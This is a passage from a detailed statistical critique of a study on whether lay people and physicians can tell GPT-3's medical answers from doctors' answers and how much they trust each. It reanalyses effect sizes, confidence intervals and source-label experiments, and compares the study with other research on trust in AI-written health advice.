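| Nov and colleagues | 392 lay people | 65.5% | 34.9% | 0.79 |
| Kaur and colleagues | 49 health professionals | 73% | 50% | 0.61 |
| *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* | 2 physicians | 36.7% | 38.3% | −0.04 |
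| *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* | Physicians | 72% | 22% | 1.36 |

Kaur's professionals correctly identified 73% of the AI messages but also attributed half of the doctors' messages to AI, so the first figure alone overstates their skill. This tendency to suspect AI was even clearer in *Comparison of Ophthalmologist and Large Language Model Chatbot Responses* (2023), where the expert panel could distinguish the sources to some extent but rated 40% of the ophthalmologists' answers as definitely written by AI.

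Length was probably one of the clues. The chatbot's answers in the ophthalmology study had a median of 129 words, against 77.5 for the human answers. In the radiation oncology study, the longer a clinician's answer was, the less likely physicians were to recognise it as a clinician's. Length was almost no help in Experiment 1, where the doctors' and AI answers were about equally short.

That is one reason not to apply its result to current chatbots, which often give long, structured replies unless someone asks them to be brief. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to newer models, which share the same architecture. But recognising AI text depends less on the architecture than on what the answers look like, and newer tests of lay people reading health text don't settle the question. Shulman's test, though published in 2026, used GPT-3.5. Rządeczka, Wodziński and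 colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, used GPT-4 to write dialogues about exercise and mental health, and 61.6% of 99 Polish students recognised that an AI was involved. However, the students saw no human-written dialogues, so we don't know how often they would have mistaken those for AI (the false-alarm rate) and can't calculate d′.

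In Ramos's review of publications from 2025 and 2026, only two of 24 results for text were statistically above 50%. This understates people's ability to recognise AI text, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, however many texts they judged. A study with very few judges could therefore hardly ever count as beating chance. For example, two raters who recognised 97% and 99% of AI-written application statements did not count. Still, larger studies in the review also found people close to 50%, including one in which 128 medical students and physicians tried to identify the origin of exam questions.

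Physicians can even do worse than chance. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists read diagnostic discussions of 31 published cases. Each case had one discussion by an AI system called CaBot and one by the medical expert who had originally discussed it. The internists named the source correctly in 16 of 62 attempts, or 26%. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so they evidently noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In one case, a physician saw "Human speech patterns" in CaBot's text and "AI speech patterns" in the doctor's.

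## How lay participants rated validity, trustworthiness and completeness

The claim that people trust AI's medical answers more than doctors' comes from Experiment 2. Shekar and colleagues gave 96 people ten medical questions each, with one answer per question. They did not say whether a doctor or AI had written each answer and, judging by Experiment 1, most participants could not tell.

Participants responded to eight items for every answer. One was about how well they understood the medical question, and those ratings hardly varied with the kind of answer. The table shows the other seven items. For validity, it gives the share of "yes" ratings, and for the rest, the mean rating on the 1-to-5 agreement scale, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

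| Item | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the response to this health question" | 3.97 (1.21) | 4.58 (0.73) | 4.48 (0.87) | < 0.0001 |
| "Is this a valid response?" | 81% | 95% | 87% | 0.011 |
| "The given response is trustworthy" | 3.85 (1.13) | 4.26 (0.86) | 4.06 (1.06) | 0.0058 |
| "The given response is complete and satisfactory" | 3.55 (1.33) | 4.03 (1.11) | 3.77 (1.30) | 0.005 |
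| "Would you follow the advice given in this response?" | 3.68 (1.20) | 4.00 (1.02) | 3.85 (1.14) | 0.094 |
| "Would you seek medical attention?" | 3.42 (1.31) | 3.56 (1.24) | 3.66 (1.28) | 0.26 |
| "Would you need to search for additional info?" | 3.94 (1.17) | 3.65 (1.35) | 3.88 (1.21) | 0.10 |

The overall p-value comes from a test of whether all three kinds of answer could have the same mean rating. It is below 0.05 for the four items about the text and above 0.05 for the three about what the participant would do next. Lay people's opinions of the answers differed, but the experiment did not detect a difference in how they would act on them. The preprint's conclusion does not mention this distinction between the items when it reports "a clear preference for AI-generated responses in all metrics" and counts persuasion among the metrics. No item measured persuasion, and the closest one,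 about following the advice, has a p-value of 0.094.

Extending the team's sequential correction to the eight overall tests raises the p-values to about 0.035 for trustworthiness and completeness and to 0.055 for validity. The validity result is only slightly above the 0.05 threshold, but it is the least certain of the four results.

### The size of the differences

Where the overall test was significant, the team compared the kinds of answer in pairs. The next table lists each difference in points and in standard deviations, with its corrected p-value.

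| Item | High-accuracy AI minus doctors | Low-accuracy AI minus doctors | High-accuracy minus low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the answer | +0.61 (0.61 SD, p < 0.0001) | +0.51 (0.48 SD, p < 0.0001) | +0.10 (0.12 SD, p = 0.39) |
| Valid | +14 percentage points (0.44 SD, p = 0.01) | +6 (0.16 SD, p = 0.28) | +8 (0.28 SD, p = 0.12) |
| Trustworthy | +0.41 (0.41 SD, p = 0.005) | +0.21 (0.19 SD, p = 0.16) | +0.20 (0.21 SD, p = 0.16) |
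| Complete and satisfactory | +0.48 (0.39 SD, p = 0.004) | +0.22 (0.17 SD, p = 0.18) | +0.26 (0.22 SD, p = 0.18) |

The preprint does not give the differences in standard deviations, but they follow from its means. A gap of 0.41 points would be large if everybody gave nearly the same rating and small if ratings were all over the scale, so researchers often divide a gap by the typical spread. Statisticians call the result Cohen's d:

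d = (mean for AI − mean for doctors) / √((SD_AI² + SD_doctors²) / 2)

For trust in high-accuracy AI answers, the spread in the denominator is almost exactly 1, so d is also 0.41. For low-accuracy AI answers, d is 0.21 / 1.10, or 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

If the ratings followed bell curves, a d of 0.41 would mean that a randomly chosen trust rating for a high-accuracy AI answer was higher than one for a doctor's answer about 61% of the time. For low-accuracy AI answers, with a d of 0.19, the figure would be about 55%. These percentages are approximate because the ratings were on a five-point scale and bunched near the top. Lay people tended to trust the high-accuracy AI answers more than the doctors' answers, but many doctors' answers got higher ratings than many of GPT-3's.

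### What "valid" measured

The team asked lay participants about validity but not accuracy, and participants could have taken "valid" to mean true, relevant to the question, or just like something a doctor might say. GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery, for example, is relevant but misleading. Another reply, in which a doctor mostly objected to the word "perform", could easily have been rated "no" by someone who found nothing false in it.

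Each kind of answer received about 320 ratings. About 60 of the ratings for doctors' answers were "no", compared with about 16 for high-accuracy AI answers. Participants may have rated the doctors lower because more of their replies seemed irrelevant, rather than because they noticed more mistakes.

The item also had no middle option. People without medical training usually can't check whether an answer is right, so their "yes" may mean little more than that nothing looked wrong. The physicians had a stricter item with a "maybe" option, so a lay "yes" and a physician's "maybe" about the same answer don't really contradict each other. The preprint's full title adds that people view AI answers "to be as valid as doctors, despite low accuracy", which compares a loose lay judgment with a strict medical one. The title in *NEJM AI* no longer mentions validity.

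### Why "not significantly different" is not "equal"

Low-accuracy AI answers scored higher than doctors' answers on validity, trustworthiness and completeness, but none of these differences was significant. In one of the preprint's headings, Shekar and colleagues warn that low-accuracy AI answers "seem equally valid and are deemed more trustworthy". This is inconsistent, because they treat the non-significant result for validity (p = 0.28) as no difference but the non-significant result for trustworthiness (p = 0.16) as a real one.

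News coverage repeated the second reading. DHInsights wrote that the preference for AI "held up even when the AI's guidance was incorrect", but the experiment did not show that participants preferred the low-accuracy answers.

The first reading is a very common mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed their own nonsignificant results, from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles took the result to mean there was no effect. They counted softer wording, such as a statement that two groups were similar. By that standard, the MIT team's "rated similarly" counts too, as does its remark that participants had "a relatively equal tendency to follow the advice", an item on which the means ranged from 3.68 to 4.00.

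A confidence interval is more useful here, because it gives the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. The preprint has none for these comparisons, but one can estimate them. Altman and Bland (2011), in *How to obtain the confidence interval from a P value*, give a formula that turns a p-value back into z, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. The team's p-values already include a correction, so that has to come off first. The comparison of high-accuracy AI with doctors had the smallest of the three p-values for trust, which the correction had multiplied by three:

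uncorrected p = 0.0050 / 3 = 0.00167

z = −0.862 + √(0.743 − 2.404 × ln 0.00167) ≈ 3.15

standard error = 0.41 / 3.15 ≈ 0.13

Each kind of answer received about the same number of ratings, so the standard error should be similar for low-accuracy AI answers. Their difference from doctors' answers was 0.21 points, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

0.21 ± 1.96 × 0.13, or roughly −0.05 to +0.47

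This interval is an estimate from rounded figures, not a result the team published. The comparison's p-value provides a check. The exact uncorrected p-value can't be recovered from the corrected one, but it must lie between 0.078 and 0.156, which would put the lower end of the interval between −0.08 and −0.02 and the upper end between 0.44 and 0.50. The same approach gives an interval of about −0.07 to +0.51 for completeness.

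So lay people may have rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers, or nearly half a point higher. Those are quite different findings, and the experiment is too small to show which is correct.

Researchers use an equivalence test to show that two things are practically equal. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure. Researchers choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference greater than the margin and the other to rule out a difference that large in the opposite direction. They can call the two things equivalent only if both tests succeed.

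Suppose the equivalence margin for trust were 0.3 points. The data rule out that lay people trusted low-accuracy AI answers 0.3 points less than doctors' answers, since that is almost four standard errors from what the team observed. But they can't rule out 0.3 points more, which is only 0.7 standard errors away (p ≈ 0.24). *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) gives a similar example, an imaginary comparison of red deer's heart rates while walking and rutting. One test succeeds and the other fails, so Halsey calls the data inconclusive.

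The two tests together amount to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Here that interval runs from about 0 to 0.42, so widening the margin would make the test succeed only if the team called a difference of 0.42 points unimportant. But the team presents a difference of 0.41 points, between high-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers, as one of its main findings.

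Halsey also gives a formula for the strongest case that a p-value can reasonably make for a difference. It yields a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is a difference with how probable they are if there is none:

largest Bayes factor = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

Based on the uncorrected p-values for trust, the data are at most about 35 times more probable if lay people rate high-accuracy AI answers differently from doctors' answers than if they rate them the same. For low-accuracy AI answers, the data are less than twice as probable if the ratings differ. This is very weak evidence of a difference, but it isn't evidence that the ratings are equal.

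### Whether participants noticed the better AI answers

High-accuracy AI answers beat doctors' answers and low-accuracy ones didn't, but this doesn't show that lay people saw a difference between the two kinds of AI answer. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). His example uses p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 (z-scores of 2.8 and 1.3), which most researchers would regard as strong evidence and no evidence, respectively. If they came from two runs of the same experiment, the gap between the results would be only 1.1 standard errors, so the same true effect could easily produce both.

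The MIT figures for trust, 0.005 and 0.16, are almost the same as Gelman's. Finding out whether participants trusted one group of AI answers more than the other requires comparing the two groups directly, and that comparison showed no significant difference for any item the team tested.

The experiment also did not show that lay people were unable to tell high-accuracy AI answers from low-accuracy ones. Participants rated the high-accuracy answers higher on understanding, validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and were more inclined to follow them. They were also less inclined to look for more information or seek medical attention afterwards. All seven differences are what one would expect if participants trusted the better answers slightly more. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people rated the same 60 AI answers on every item, so a few weak answers could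 have shifted all seven averages. The high- and low-accuracy answers also addressed different questions.

If lay people really do trust high-accuracy answers 0.20 points more than low-accuracy ones, an experiment with a standard error of 0.13 would produce a significant difference only about a third of the time, even without the correction for multiple comparisons. To find out whether they do, the team would need more answers in each group, preferably with high- and low-accuracy answers to the same questions.

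### Trust in answers that physicians doubted

Participants gave the low-accuracy AI answers an average of 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness and called them valid 87% of the time, although physicians had judged the same answers debatable, dependent on the situation or wrong. Participants did not rate these answers clearly lower than doctors' answers, which suggests they did not notice the problems the physicians saw.

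The lower end of the confidence interval, which matters most for this argument, is about −0.05, so the data rule out that lay people trusted the low-accuracy AI answers much less than the doctors' answers. The team did not need to claim equality or a preference to show a worrying result. It could have said, with much better support, that lay people trusted the AI answers physicians doubted only slightly less, if at all, than the doctors' answers.

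The 4.06 itself is harder to interpret. The pool contained no plainly absurd answers, so we don't know how low participants would have rated one. If they would have given it a 1, then 4.06 indicates real confidence. But many of them may have tended to agree with whatever statement they were shown, as survey respondents often do. The doctors' answers got 3.85 despite typos and missing words, so ratings were generous overall.

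After low-accuracy AI answers, participants leaned towards agreeing that they would need to search for more information (3.88) and that they would seek medical attention (3.66). The preprint concludes with a warning about the danger of relying "solely" on AI answers. These averages suggest that many participants did not intend to do that, even if they found the answers trustworthy, although they were only saying what they would do about somebody else's problem.

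### Harmful advice and unnecessary care

The preprint's abstract goes further, stating that participants "indicated a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" in low-accuracy AI answers and would "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention" because of them. These are the most alarming claims in the study, and Experiment 2 does not support them well.

For the low-accuracy AI answers, participants' average ratings were 3.85 for following the advice and 3.66 for seeking medical attention. Both are on the "agree" side of the scale, so "high tendency" is a defensible, if generous, description of the first. However, neither rating differed significantly between the three kinds of answer. Participants were slightly more willing to follow the high-accuracy AI answers (4.00). The low-accuracy AI answers had the highest average for seeking medical attention, 0.24 points above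 doctors' answers, but this could easily be chance (overall p = 0.26).

A more basic problem is that nobody judged whether the advice was harmful or the care unnecessary. The physicians' form had no item on whether the person in the question needed to see a doctor.

Some of the people asking questions clearly did need medical attention. One had had a constant headache since a traumatic brain injury four years earlier, suspected a nerve condition called occipital neuralgia and asked how to diagnose it. GPT-3 replied that diagnosis usually takes a medical history, a physical examination and further tests such as scans or nerve studies, which can't be done at home. A participant who read this and strongly agreed with seeking medical attention would have understood the answer correctly, and the doctor on HealthTap also recommended seeking it. The football player who asked how to tape his hands,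 however, had no injury, so it is hard to see why any answer would lead him to go to a clinic.

Ratings for this item must therefore have depended heavily on the question. Consistent with this, differences between participants and between individual question-and-answer pairs accounted for about 47% of the variation in ratings for seeking medical attention, more than for any other item about the answers. The three groups of answers covered partly different questions, so the low-accuracy group could have had the highest average simply because more of its questions came from people who should see a doctor.

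The item about following advice has its own difficulty because some answers contain no advice. GPT-3's sentence on lung surgery recommends nothing, so a participant who agreed to "follow" it may have meant having the operation, asking a surgeon about it or just accepting the statement. Other answers advise seeing a professional. GPT-3 told the person with the pacemaker to talk to a healthcare provider before using marijuana, and anyone who followed that advice would also be seeking medical attention. If that answer was in the low-accuracy group, this sensible response would count, under the abstract's wording, as both following potentially harmful advice and seeking unnecessary care.

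Finally, participants were told to imagine asking their own doctor when they answered the three items about next steps. The comparison between kinds of answer is still valid, because the instruction was the same for all of them. But most people would be readier to follow advice from their own doctor than from an unknown website, so the average of 3.85 probably overstates how many would act on the same words from a chatbot. The instruction also makes the item about medical attention rather odd. Someone asking their doctor a question is already getting medical attention, so participants had to guess whether the team meant another appointment, a specialist or an emergency room.

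The team could have tested the two claims by adding only a few items to the physicians' form. Physicians could have recorded what might happen to a person who followed each answer, and whether that person should see a doctor anyway. The team could then have checked whether lay people were willing to follow the dangerous answers in particular.

### Understanding as a possible cause of trust

The largest differences in Experiment 2 were in how well participants thought they understood the answers. People may have trusted GPT-3's answers more because they could follow them.

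Someone who can't understand a reply has no good reason to call it trustworthy, and certainly none to call it complete and satisfactory. A low rating for the doctor who wrote "zero basis to believe healthy" might reflect confusion about the wording rather than a judgement of the medical content.

The figures only partly fit this explanation. Low-accuracy AI answers had about 84% of the high-accuracy answers' advantage in understanding (0.51 out of 0.61), but only about half of their advantage in trustworthiness (0.21 out of 0.41) and a little less than half for validity and completeness. If trust had risen in proportion to understanding, the low-accuracy answers would have scored about 4.19 for trustworthiness instead of 4.06. The 0.13-point difference might mean that participants noticed some weakness in the content, but it is only one standard error, so it might be due to chance.

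The influence could also run the other way, because people who like an answer tend to rate everything about it favourably, including its clarity. The item recorded only whether participants felt they understood the answer, and nobody tested them on what it said. GPT-3's sentence on lung surgery is easy to read, but a person could be quite sure they understood it and still come away thinking the operation might help. Clarity would then increase trust without improving the reader's knowledge, which is close to what the team fears.

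The size of the gap in understanding is also uncertain. In Experiment 1, different people read answers from the same pool of 90, and the AI answers' advantage was less than half as large as in Experiment 2, at 0.21 points for the high-accuracy group and 0.24 for the low-accuracy group. The items about trust and completeness may have made people in Experiment 2 read more critically, or the participants in the two experiments may have differed. Either way, the second decimal place in these averages deserves little weight.

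The team could use its existing data to examine the role of understanding. Every participant rated both understanding and trust for each answer, so adding the understanding ratings to the statistical model would show how much of the gap in trust remains between answers that people found equally clear. According to the preprint, the team will put the raw data in a public repository, which would let others run the same analysis. This analysis could not prove that clarity causes trust, since a general liking for an answer would affect both ratings. Proving that would take an experiment with edited versions of the doctors' answers.

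## What changed when lay participants were told a source

Experiment 3 comes closer to showing what lay people think of AI as an adviser than Experiment 2, whose participants did not know which answers came from GPT-3. Shekar and colleagues gave another 100 people the same eight items about answers from the same pool of 90, but first showed each person a randomly chosen source label. It read "The responses to each medical question were given by a Doctor", or the same sentence with "Artificial Intelligence (A.I.)" or "Doctor assisted by A.I." instead. The label applied to all ten answers the person rated. Since GPT-3 wrote two-thirds of the pool, the AI label was true of about two-thirds of the answers, the doctor label of about one-third, and the "Doctor assisted by A.I." label of none.

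The table shows the mean trust ratings on the 1-to-5 agreement scale, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Kind of answer | Label: doctor | Label: AI | Label: doctor assisted by AI | Overall p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI answers | 4.55 (0.76) | 4.10 (0.78) | 4.10 (0.94) | 0.0042 |
| Doctors' answers | 4.15 (0.92) | 3.87 (1.03) | 3.75 (1.11) | 0.022 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 4.09 (0.93) | 3.93 (0.90) | 4.01 (0.95) | 0.49 |

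Participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label said "doctor" than when it said "AI" (corrected p = 0.013) or "doctor assisted by AI" (corrected p = 0.010). For doctors' answers, trust differed significantly only between the "doctor" and "doctor assisted by AI" labels (p = 0.021). The labels had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy AI answers, or on any of the other seven items for any kind of answer. Participants called about 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, whatever the label.

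Some of those null results may come from the design. The three items about next steps again had participants imagine asking their own doctor, even if they had just read that an AI wrote everything, which could easily have weakened the AI label's effect. The preprint also reports no check on whether participants remembered or believed the label. Those who saw typos such as "iif" and "circulaiton" after reading the AI label may well have doubted it.

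### How much the 24 tests matter

Even if the labels had no effect at all, two or more of Experiment 3's 24 tests would give p-values below 0.05 about a third of the time, assuming the tests were independent. Extending the team's sequential correction to all 24 tests gives:

high-accuracy AI answers: 0.0042 × 24 ≈ 0.10

doctors' answers: 0.022 × 23 ≈ 0.51

Neither result would be significant after this correction. The correction is too strict if trust was the team's main outcome, because then only three tests count and the p-values become 0.013 and 0.044. But the team doesn't report in the preprint that it chose trust as its main outcome before seeing the data.

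The groups were also small. The preprint does not report how many people saw each label, but an even split would be about 33. In Experiment 2 every participant could rate all three kinds of answer, whereas here the comparison is between different people, so a few generous raters in one group can shift its average. Among ratings for high-accuracy AI answers, participants' agreement that they understood the *question* averaged 4.18 under the doctor label and 3.77 under the AI label. The label on an answer should hardly affect whether a reader understands the question, yet this gap is nearly as large as the one for trust. It was not significant (p = 0.12) and was much smaller for the other two kinds of answer, so it is probably due to chance, which could also have contributed to the trust result.

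The method used earlier for Experiment 2 gives a standard error of about 0.16 points for the comparison of labels. For high-accuracy AI answers, the 95% interval for the doctor label's advantage over the AI label is therefore roughly 0.13 to 0.77 points. In an experiment this size, a difference must exceed about 0.3 points to be statistically significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. If the true effect is smaller than that, any significant result will exaggerate it.

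The doctor label significantly raised trust in high-accuracy AI answers but not in low-accuracy ones, which Shekar and colleagues describe as a "synergistic effect" in which a good answer and a desirable source have to coincide. This interpretation again treats the difference between a significant and a non-significant result as if it were itself significant. The doctor label's advantage over the AI label was 0.45 points for high-accuracy AI answers and 0.16 points for low-accuracy ones, and the preprint reports no test of whether those two advantages differ. A simpler reading is that the label matters somewhat for every kind of answer. Its average effect across all three kinds was about 0.30 points, or a third of a standard deviation, which is close to what much larger experiments have found.

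### Trusting a text and trusting a source

Blind ratings measure how people react to a text, while label experiments keep the text the same and change its stated author to measure how people react to the source. The headline that people trust AI over doctors presents a result about texts as one about sources. Someone who doesn't know that an AI wrote an answer can be said to trust the answer, but not AI. DHInsights, for example, put the heading "AI advice wins patient trust (even if it's wrong)" above an account that correctly notes that participants did not know the source.

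Participants in Experiment 3 were told a source for each answer, and on average they trusted each kind of answer more when the label named a doctor than when it named an AI. So the study's only evidence about lay people's trust in AI as a source suggests the opposite of the headline.

Participants still rated GPT-3's high-accuracy answers above doctors' answers under all three labels, by 0.40, 0.23 and 0.35 points. The average lead was 0.33 points, close to the 0.41 in the blind ratings. GPT-3's low-accuracy answers led by an average of only 0.09 points, compared with 0.21 in Experiment 2, which is another reason to doubt that people prefer them to doctors' answers.

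People who consult a chatbot usually know it is one, so the ratings of answers whose label happened to be true come closest to their situation. Doctors' answers labeled as a doctor's scored 4.15 for trust. High-accuracy AI answers labeled as AI scored 4.10, and low-accuracy ones 3.93. With true labels, the high-accuracy AI answers lost their lead over the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones fell slightly behind. The preprint does not make these comparisons, and with so few people per label, each difference could be off by 0.3 points or more. A fair summary of the study would still have to include them, but the news stories did not.

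### How people can prefer AI's text and a doctor's name

These two preferences are consistent. A lay reader can see whether an answer is clear, polite and on topic, but usually can't see whether it is correct. The author's identity is useful evidence of correctness, since a doctor has training, a licence to lose and experience with patients. A reader who likes GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery would have good reason to trust it more if told that a surgeon wrote it, even though the label is false and would mislead them.

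The clearest evidence that the same people hold both preferences comes from Duke University Health System. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 members of its patient advisory committee in late 2023. Almost all committee members were current or former patients, and the respondents' median age was 57, so they were much closer to the people who use medical care than the MIT participants were. Each respondent read up to three imaginary exchanges with a clinician, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written the reply. Regardless of who wrote it, the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI, or gave no source.

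Respondents rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They preferred AI's text by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.23 to 0.37) and a human label over an AI label by 0.13 points (0.05 to 0.22). The researchers found no interaction, meaning no sign that the effect of the label depended on who had really written the reply. If the two effects simply add up, the four combinations compare as follows:

| Who wrote the reply | Label | Satisfaction relative to the lowest combination |
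|---|---|---|
| AI | Human | +0.43 |
| AI | AI | +0.30 |
| Physician | Human | +0.13 |
| Physician | AI | 0 |

When the labels were accurate, AI replies still scored 0.17 points higher than human ones. AI replies labeled as human scored highest, which should worry any health system deciding whether to tell patients about AI drafts. Among people who saw an AI label, 78% were satisfied, compared with 82% of those who saw a human label. Cavalier and colleagues still argue for disclosure, saying that patients have a right to know and that the loss in satisfaction is small.

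The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the physicians', which may have explained part of their advantage. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, removed most of the difference in length by asking GPT-4 for answers about as long as those of health professionals. Each of their 142 survey participants, most of them under 25, read answers from only one real source, but some answers were labeled as human and others as AI. These participants too trusted the AI's answers more than the professionals', and trusted answers more when they were labeled as human. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both findings. The researchers had excluded any GPT-4 answer that strayed from the topic of the professional's answer or contained harmful content, so the AI answers were again a selected set, like the high-accuracy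 group in the MIT study.

Earlier research on trust in human and AI information is mixed, according to Sun and colleagues, who list the MIT study among the studies that found higher trust in AI. Separating studies that varied the text from those that varied the source label resolves much of the apparent conflict.

### Larger label experiments

The best-known experiment on source labels with lay people is *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, *Nature Medicine*, 2024). All participants saw the same four replies, about quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. They read that the author was a physician, an AI, or both together. Only the third label was accurate, because ChatGPT had drafted the replies and a physician had edited and checked them.

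In the first study, with 1,050 people, the physician label raised reliability ratings by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the AI label (95% interval 0.13 to 0.43) and empathy ratings by 0.27. In the second study, with 1,230 people representative of the UK in age, gender and ethnicity, the effects on both ratings were at least 0.21. Participants were also less willing to follow advice labeled as AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. This did not appear in Experiment 3, perhaps because it was much smaller or because participants were instructed to imagine a doctor.

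Labels made no difference to how easy people found the replies to understand. Reis and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did not simply rate AI lower on everything. It also suggests that labels have more effect on judgments readers can't check themselves, such as whether a reply is reliable, than on those they can, such as whether they understood it.

At the end of the second study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. About 19% saved it under the physician label, about 19% under the AI label, and 23% under the combined label, but the differences were not significant. Saving a link takes only a click and shows curiosity more than trust, but it suggests that people who rate AI advice lower may still want to try it.

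*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) reports a newer experiment, conducted in July 2025 with 1,502 American adults. The researchers attributed advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Credibility ratings for advice about cholesterol and chest pain averaged 3.53 out of 5 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Presenting the AI as a medical specialist did not detectably improve its ratings.

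The researchers also varied whether the advice was intuitive. All of it was accurate, but some participants read advice that went against common expectations, such as that full-fat dairy is fine for someone cutting carbohydrates to lower cholesterol. Intuitive advice scored 3.46 and counterintuitive advice 3.12, and the penalty for counterintuitive advice was larger for chest pain (0.48 points) than for diet (0.20). The message and the source affected credibility about equally, but the message mattered more when participants judged whether the patient should take the advice. Landrum and colleagues conclude more broadly that the message outweighs the source. This matters for the low-accuracy AI answers in the MIT study. If lay people judge advice largely by whether it fits what they expect, a wrong answer that sounds reasonable will do well under any label.

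| Study | People | Outcome | Advantage of human over AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 100 | Trust | 0.16 to 0.45 points out of 5, depending on the kind of answer |
| Reis and colleagues, first study | 1,050 | Reliability | 0.28 SD |
| Reis and colleagues, second study | 1,230 | Willingness to follow | At least 0.31 SD |
| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 | Satisfaction | 0.13 points out of 5 |
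| Landrum and colleagues | 1,502 | Credibility | 0.32 to 0.40 points out of 5 (roughly 0.3 to 0.4 SD) |

These effects are mostly small. Labels probably have somewhat less effect in daily life than in two of the experiments. Landrum and colleagues, and Reis and colleagues in their second study, excluded anyone who could not correctly name the source, but many people skim past the notice that a message comes from an AI.

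Experiment 3 had no group without a label, so it can't show whether a doctor label adds trust or an AI label reduces it. The Duke survey had such a group, and satisfaction without a label was 0.09 points higher than with the AI label and did not differ significantly from satisfaction with the human label. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that patients assume a human wrote to them unless they learn otherwise. That is plausible for messages from a clinic but would be less so for text on an unfamiliar website.

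### A doctor who uses AI

Shekar and colleagues recommend that doctors and AI work together, but in their experiment, answers labeled "doctor assisted by AI" were rated no better than those labeled "AI." They acknowledge that these ratings seem to contradict their recommendation. Reis and colleagues found the same thing with ten times as many participants. Answers with their combined label were rated significantly lower for reliability and empathy than answers with the physician label, and no differently from answers with the AI label.

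Even a brief mention of AI can affect how people see a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or didn't mention AI. Trustworthiness averaged 3.88 when AI wasn't mentioned and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it was. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.32 when the doctor used AI only for administrative work, which has little to do with medical judgement. Participants may have drawn conclusions about the doctor's effort or attention, but the ratings alone can't show that.

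What the AI contributes probably matters too. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), a Penn State news release, describes an experiment in which 135 adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who asked an AI for a second opinion. When the AI agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. The label "Doctor assisted by AI" leaves out what the AI contributed, so readers have to imagine it.

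The wording of a disclosure may help a little. In a survey by Cavalier and colleagues, 893 respondents ranked five ways of disclosing AI involvement. The most common first choice, at 33%, named Dr. T. as the author and added that automated tools had supported the writing. It puts the doctor first and avoids the term AI. But the researchers did not test whether this wording would have prevented the drop in satisfaction.

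### Whether labels matter less now

Evidence up to mid-2025 does not show that the preference for a human label is fading, although Cavalier and colleagues predicted it would as people got used to AI. The gap that Landrum and colleagues found is at least as large as the one in the first study by Reis and colleagues. These results make a large decline unlikely, but the two experiments differ too much to establish a trend. One compared AI with physicians and the other with a nurse, and they asked about different qualities.

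In Landrum's data, participants with more experience of generative AI thought all the sources more competent, including the human nurse, than less experienced participants did. The human nurse's lead over the AI nurse was somewhat smaller among the more experienced participants, but not significantly so (p = 0.11). At the time, 29% of the sample had never used a generative AI tool, so the result may already be out of date.

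Attitudes to medicine made a clearer difference. Participants who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" tended to give the AI nurse higher competence ratings (a correlation of 0.18). ChatGPT's ratings showed no such pattern, which would be surprising if these participants simply preferred machines to medical authority. The correlation is weak, and the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

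## How physicians' ratings compared with lay ratings

Lay participants trusted an answer slightly less when it was labeled as written by an AI. In a small additional experiment by Shekar and colleagues, physicians seemed to react more strongly to knowing the source. This matters for the lay results too, because the physicians who decided which AI answers counted as accurate knew the source.

Three of the four physicians who had sorted the AI answers gave ratings knowing who had written each answer. They had already scored GPT-3's answers to all 150 questions this way, and now they scored the doctors' answers to the same questions. Six other physicians from the same institutions rated answers without knowing the source, in two groups of three. The first group received doctors' answers to a random 75 of the questions and GPT-3's answers to the other 75. For each question, the second group received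 the answer that the first group had not.

The mirrored sets were a good idea. No blinded physician saw two answers to the same question, so none could mark one down for being worse than the other. Each physician also rated 75 answers of each kind, so an unusually strict one would have lowered both averages about equally.

### Blind and told ratings

The team collected six ratings of every answer, three from raters who didn't know its source and three from raters who had been told. They added up each set of three, so scores run from 3 (three noes) to 9 (three yeses). The table shows the average scores over 150 answers, with standard deviations in parentheses.

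| Condition | Scale | Doctors' answers | AI answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
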